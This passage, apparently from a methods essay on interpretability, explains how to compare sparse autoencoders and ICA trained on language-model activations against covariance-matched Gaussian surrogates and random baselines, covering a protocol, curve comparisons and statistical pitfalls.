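Including weak examples increased the trained SAE's lead over random directions from about 2:1 to about 6:1. This is expected from the calculation with 50,000 words, since a random latent's strongest firings come from far fewer words than its weak ones. Scores based only on the strongest examples therefore tend to overstate how interpretable a structureless baseline is.

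Shen also checked the latents against expert annotations of 167 attributes of clinical trials, such as pregnancy or allergy. Of these attributes, 58 had an SAE latent that detected them reasonably well, while 19 had a random direction that did. But the predictor built on random directions was about as accurate as the one built on the SAE. All these results come from one SAE on one layer and from clinical text, and the random directions were chosen without accounting for the covariance of the activations.

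An SAE trained on a covariance-matched surrogate could do better than these random directions on real text. Its encoder would favour high-variance axes, some of which may correspond to properties a person could name, such as a passage's topic or a word's position in its sentence. The only contrary measurement comes from the Frozen Encoder with cov directions, which did worse than the iso version on Gemma's layer 12, with a probing accuracy of 0.609 and an explained variance of 0.112. But that encoder was random, and a trained one could avoid using so many similar directions.

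### How large are the gaps?

Saying that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs overstates the results. Korznikov and colleagues compared 30 pairs of trained and frozen SAEs, covering three layers, two SAE types and five baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 pairs, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. If there were no differences, we would expect only one or two significant results out of 30 on each metric. With three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

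The interpretability scores come from a single run, so they have no such test. Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times and estimated that two single scores must differ by 0.016 for automated interpretability, and by 0.035 for probing with one latent, before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is barely above the 0.016 threshold. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they leave out the variation between SAEs trained with different seeds, and the two studies scored interpretability with different settings.

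Neither group concludes that SAEs learn nothing. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture no more from trained networks than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. One commenter in the forum discussion also blamed the evaluation methods and expected latents from random networks to be of much lower quality.

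Some benchmarks can even score an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin found that four SAEs' scores on targeted probe perturbation got worse as they trained, at least when the test removed 50 or more latents. Liu and Han used this test when they removed the components most associated with a class, so ICA's lead over public SAEs there is weaker evidence than it seemed. A Gaussian baseline might also do well on it.

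## How should surrogate and real results be compared?

A fair comparison runs the method under equally good conditions on both datasets and reports the size of the difference. The main danger is running the surrogate experiment badly, because an SAE with settings that suit real activations but not Gaussian ones will make the real activations seem to have more higher-order structure than they do.

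### A protocol for one layer

1. Split the text into training, tuning and test sets by document, so that no document contributes tokens to two sets.
2. Centre and scale the activations with constants estimated from the training set, and fit the Gaussian to the result.
3. Draw surrogate training, tuning and test sets of the same sizes as the real ones.
4. Tune the learning rate and other settings separately on real and surrogate data, with the same number of trials for each.
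5. Train at five or more sparsity levels, with several seeds. Give each surrogate run its own draw as well as its own seed.
6. Evaluate every SAE on both test sets.
7. Run PCA on both datasets. If its explained variance differs between the two test sets, the covariances don't match well enough.

Simon and colleagues traced most early deaths of latents to the mean of the activations, so centring only one of the datasets would distort any comparison of dead latents. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a small network trained on the board game Othello, scales all activations by a single number so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. This makes sparsity penalties easier to compare across layers and keeps the shape of the covariance.

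The real and surrogate runs should use the same number of distinct samples. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 drawn from a pool of 5 million activations, so they used each activation about 16 times. A surrogate run with fresh samples at every step could not overfit, while the real run could. The surrogate run should therefore also draw from a fixed pool of 5 million samples.

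Separate tuning departs from the checklist that Korznikov and colleagues propose for new types of SAE, which uses identical hyperparameters for trained SAEs and frozen baselines. Identical hyperparameters are reasonable when both use the same activations. On different data, the same L1 penalty can produce a very different L0, and the best learning rate may change too. Even on the same network, the eight types of SAE in *From States to Dynamics* had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808 with default settings. The study then set a common target of 219 and used the version of each type with the closest L0.

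The number of surrogate runs limits how small a p-value can be. If $b$ of $B$ surrogate runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this test is valid for any $B$, and that 20 runs are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. Even 20 runs take a lot of compute for large SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor for each SAE, so 20 surrogate runs at each of five sparsity levels would take 1,200 hours per layer. Doing 20 runs at one level chosen in advance and three at each of the others would reduce this to 384 hours, not counting the tuning. Testing ICA takes much less compute, because the same runs on standard normal noise can be reused for every layer with the same number of dimensions and samples.

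### Comparing whole curves

Comparing real and surrogate results at the same L0 can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them at the same explained variance. For example, suppose 30% of the coordinates in each real sample are nonzero, all with the same magnitude and with random positions and signs. The Gaussian copy then has equal variance in every direction. The table gives derived values for a simple code that keeps the largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

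| Share of coordinates kept | Explained variance, sparse data | Explained variance, Gaussian copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 19% | 63% | 63% |
| 30% | 100% | 78% |

With 10% of the coordinates, the Gaussian copy is easier to reconstruct than the sparse data, because its largest coordinates are much larger than the others, while the nonzero coordinates of the sparse data are all equal. A researcher who compared the datasets only at this sparsity would miss the structure in the sparse data. But explaining 90% of the variance takes 27% of the coordinates for the sparse data and 44% for the Gaussian copy. The full reconstruction-sparsity frontier shows both results and where the curves cross.

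Even when the curves don't cross, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. For the Laplace data discussed earlier, keeping 10% of the coordinates explains 16 percentage points more variance than for Gaussian data, while keeping 50% explains only 4 points more. But the ratio of the Gaussian error to the Laplace error grows from 1.4 to 2.1. A study should therefore report the explained variance on both datasets, so that readers can calculate either measure.

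A dominant principal component can hide nearly all of the gap. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly on both datasets, the gap in total explained variance is only $1-w_1$ times the gap in the remaining directions. With $w_1 = 99.9\%$, a gap of 20 percentage points in those directions becomes 0.02 points in the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that training on whitened activations lowered the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value, so whether whitening helped depended on the measure. For layers with a dominant component, the frontiers should be plotted both with and without it.

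### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Evaluating every SAE on both test sets produces a two-by-two table. The explained variances below are invented examples for SAEs with the same width and an L0 of 32.

| | Tested on real activations | Tested on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real activations | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Trained on the surrogate | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The 0.84 is the result that SAE papers usually report, and the 0.60 is what an SAE can achieve when the data have no structure beyond a mean and a covariance. The difference of 0.24 has two parts. On real activations, the SAE trained on them scores 0.18 higher than the surrogate-trained SAE. Both are tested on the same data, so this is the benefit of having learned from higher-order structure. The other 0.06 is how much higher the surrogate-trained SAE scores on real activations than on surrogate ones. In this example,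 real activations are slightly easier to reconstruct, even with a dictionary that was never fitted to their higher-order structure.

The 0.55 measures how well the dictionary learned from real activations performs on surrogate data, which lacks higher-order structure. It should be lower than 0.60, because that dictionary uses some latents for clusters or sparse features that the surrogate doesn't have. With perfect training and equal L0, each SAE should score higher than the other on the kind of data it was trained on. If the surrogate-trained SAE scored higher on real activations, we would suspect a fault in the other SAE's training.

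A TopK SAE keeps the same L0 in all four cells. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs don't, because their firing thresholds were learned on one dataset and may let more or fewer latents fire on the other. When L0 differs, one can readjust the thresholds on the tuning set or compare the frontiers again.

Automated interpretability scores belong only in the left-hand column, where the surrogate-trained SAE provides the baseline.

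For ICA, the natural entry in each cell is the typical excess kurtosis of the components on held-out data. It should be close to zero in both right-hand cells, where the components are tested on the surrogate, whichever dataset ICA was fitted to. Components fitted to the surrogate are an arbitrary rotation of the whitened activations. Testing them on real activations therefore provides the control that Liu and Han's comparison of ICA with PCA lacked.

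### Why standard deviations can mislead

Suppose the surrogate runs in this invented example have a standard deviation of 0.002. The real SAE's score of 0.84 is then 120 standard deviations above their mean of 0.60. In a second invented layer, the real SAE scores 0.606, and the surrogate runs have a mean of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. This difference of 12 standard deviations would pass any conventional test, but the improvement is very small. The real SAE leaves 1.5% less error than its surrogate counterpart on this layer, compared with 60% less on the first.

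Explained variance normally varies little between seeds, because it is averaged over a huge number of samples and depends on thousands of latents. Most of the standard deviations that Korznikov and colleagues report for it across three seeds are 0.001 or less. More test data reduces the spread further, so the same small difference equals more standard deviations even though the activations haven't changed. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that a small change to the loss lowered the error outside the first component from 0.1394 to 0.1387. This was more than two standard deviations across seeds, but they sensibly treated the error as roughly constant.

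The spread of the surrogate runs also does not include the uncertainty in the real result. If using other seeds and documents would change the real score by 0.006, the difference on the second layer is about one combined standard deviation instead of 12. Delisle and Tan estimated this kind of uncertainty by resampling their 75 test articles 1,000 times, which requires no further training.

A change in the null's spread can reverse a trend measured in null standard deviations. When Quigley removed three dense clusters from the GloVe vectors, the excess overlap between neighbourhoods fell by 27% in raw units but rose from 45 to 54 null standard deviations. A report should therefore give the difference in raw units first, then the standard deviations of both the real and the surrogate runs.

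Testing latents individually can also produce many false positives. If an SAE has 24,576 latents and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 1,200 will pass. The surrogate provides an estimate of these false positives. If 600 latents exceed some threshold on real activations, and an average of 30 do in a surrogate-trained SAE, about 5% of the 600 could be false positives (again with invented numbers). *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits this proportion using knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that serve as controls. It selected 129 latents as relevant to a labelled task, with a target of at most 10% false positives.

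### Comparing dictionaries

Three pairs of SAE dictionaries should be compared under the same matching rule: two trained on real activations, two trained on surrogates, and one of each. If 45% of latents recur across the real runs and 30% across the surrogate runs, shared covariance could account for much of the recurrence in the real runs. Comparing a real run with a surrogate run helps identify which latents this explanation might cover. If a latent learned from real activations has a close match in a surrogate-trained dictionary, its recurrence is weak evidence of higher-order structure.

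A single dominant direction can be enough to create a match. For two decoder directions $d$ and $d'$ of length one and a first principal component $v_1$, the cosine is

$$d\cdot d' = (d\cdot v_1)(d'\cdot v_1) + d_\perp\cdot d'_\perp,$$

where $d_\perp$ and $d'_\perp$ are the parts at right angles to $v_1$. If both directions have a cosine of 0.84 with $v_1$, the first term is already 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, even if the rest is unrelated.

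To check for this, Delisle and Tan matched latents by their full directions, then removed the first component and measured the cosines again. For the 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B whose removal most increased the model's prediction error, the average cosine fell from 0.27 to 0.11. After they added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss, the cosine was 0.93 with the first component and 0.91 without it, so the better agreement did not come from that component.

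A dominant direction can also make latents less reproducible. In the models most affected, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Delisle and Tan attribute this to the many ways a TopK SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction $v_1$. It can use one latent that points along $v_1$, or two latents that tilt away from it in opposite directions, so that their perpendicular components cancel. The second solution works for any perpendicular direction, and different seeds lead to different ones. A Gaussian surrogate with the same dominant component would allow the same solutions, so low recurrence among these latents doesn't show that the activations lack higher-order structure.

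Measures of subspace overlap need a baseline. Delisle and Tan selected latents partly aligned with the first component and measured how much the subspaces spanned by those latents overlap between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.68 in GPT-2, where random subspaces of the same dimensions would give 0.59, and 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B, where they would give 0.03. Subspaces from two surrogate runs would probably overlap more than random ones, so they would provide a stricter baseline.

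### What each null model can show

No single null model suits every claim. *Null importance* (2026) analyses what it means for a feature to be irrelevant to a prediction, and argues that methods should be benchmarked against each other only if they target the same notion of irrelevance. The same caution applies to baselines for SAEs and ICA.

| Null model | Question | What beating it does not show |
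|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Do the activations differ from round noise? | That they have structure beyond the covariance |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | Does the result require more than the mean and covariance? | That training created the structure, or that the network uses it |
| Norm-preserving Gaussian | Does it require more than the covariance and variation in length? | That the directions found are the only good ones |
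| Permuted coordinates | Does it depend on relations between coordinates? | That those relations go beyond correlation |
| Random weights | Does it depend on the network's training? | That the difference isn't due to a change in covariance |
| Frozen dictionary | Does it depend on learning the directions? | That the activations have higher-order structure |

The last row may be surprising. A trained SAE should also beat a frozen random dictionary on an elongated Gaussian, because training can move latents towards the high-variance directions. Beating a frozen dictionary shows that learning helped, but the SAE may have learned only the covariance.

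Quigley gives rules for comparing a result with two nulls, the covariance-matched Gaussian and data with permuted coordinates, because using both can be more informative than using one. If a result differs from the Gaussian but not from the permuted data, the distributions of the individual coordinates are enough to explain it. If it differs from the permuted data but not from the Gaussian, the covariance is enough. If it differs from both, the explanation is either structure that neither null preserves or a combination of the covariance and the coordinate distributions.

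*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further nulls, such as resetting one block of the network, using a partly trained network, or applying a random rotation to the activations. The rotation would be of little use for SAEs because, as shown earlier, rotating the data and the SAE together leaves the loss unchanged, so an SAE should reconstruct the rotated activations equally well. Rotation is a better test for claims about individual neurons, because it replaces the network's own coordinates with random ones.

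### Is the Gaussian null too easy to reject?

The main objection to the Gaussian surrogate is that we already know activations aren't Gaussian, because text consists of discrete words, some common and most rare. With enough tokens, a test will reject the Gaussian null hypothesis on every layer of every model, so we can't use the rejection to learn which layers or methods are interesting.

*PhysSAE* encountered this problem with a different null, which shuffled a concept's values across points in space and time to test whether latents in physics networks tracked the concept. Shuffling destroys smoothness, and every concept in the study passed the test by more than five standard deviations. The study instead compared each network with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, all analysed in the same way, and required a score above the 95th percentile of these controls.

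The objection holds for bare significance tests, because a p-value for the difference between real and Gaussian activations is nearly useless when the sample is large. The size of the difference is still informative, since the theory doesn't predict it. Higher-order structure might account for 2 percentage points of explained variance on one layer and 40 on another.

A graded series of nulls shows where that difference comes from. To continue the invented example, suppose SAEs score 0.34 on an isotropic Gaussian, 0.60 on the covariance-matched one, 0.63 on the norm-preserving one and 0.84 on real activations. Covariance then adds 0.26, variation in length adds 0.03, and other structure adds 0.21. Each increase can be attributed this way because each null keeps the properties of the previous one and adds one more.

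The series can go further. One could give every word $w$ its own mean activation $m_w$ and add Gaussian noise with the average covariance within words:

$$x = m_w + L_{\text{within}}\,\varepsilon.$$

If the words keep their real frequencies, this surrogate has the same overall mean and covariance as the activations, because the total covariance is the covariance of the word means plus the average covariance within each word. It also preserves the heavy tails that come from rare words. Each sample belongs to a known word, so automated interpretability scores can be computed, at least for descriptions that depend on single words. An SAE that did clearly better on real activations than on this surrogate would have found structure beyond word identity, for example in how context changes a word's activation.

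A weak null is also useful when a result fails to beat it. For example, covariance alone can produce the opposed pairs of dense latents described earlier. The easier the null is to reject, the more it counts against a measure to give the same value on both datasets, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a difference.

### Structure in the activations and use by the network

If a method does better on real activations than on their Gaussian copies, this shows only that the activations have higher-order structure that the method can exploit. *Morphological complexity of NGC 628* (2026) similarly compares an image of a galaxy with Gaussian images that have the same power spectrum, and treats systematic differences as a sign of higher-order spatial organisation. These differences don't identify the physical process that produced them.

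The structure in a neural network's activations may simply come from the text. A direction can respond to a rare word because the word's embedding is still present in the activation, even if no later layer uses that direction. To show that the network uses the direction, one has to change the activation along it and observe the effect on the output.

Even then, a large effect may reveal little about what a latent represents. Delisle and Tan set latents to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's predictions worsened. In the models dominated by one component, most of the top latents were the irreproducible ones described above. Removing only the part of each latent at right angles to the first component caused 88–100% of the damage in four of these models. This suggests that the damage came largely from breaking the cancellation between latents.

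They also tried to use the top-ranked latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, without affecting the choice when another noun changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they excluded latents partly aligned with the first component, it rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. Success on a specific test like this, with a control edit, is better evidence that a model uses the latents than general damage to the model is.

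A further control for such experiments is to make changes of the same size along directions learned from a Gaussian surrogate. If these changes alter the model's behaviour just as selectively, the higher-order structure contributed nothing to the result.

If a direction looks the same in the real activations and the surrogate, we have no statistical reason to single it out, but the network may still use it. A later layer can compute any linear combination of the coordinates, including one whose distribution is perfectly Gaussian.
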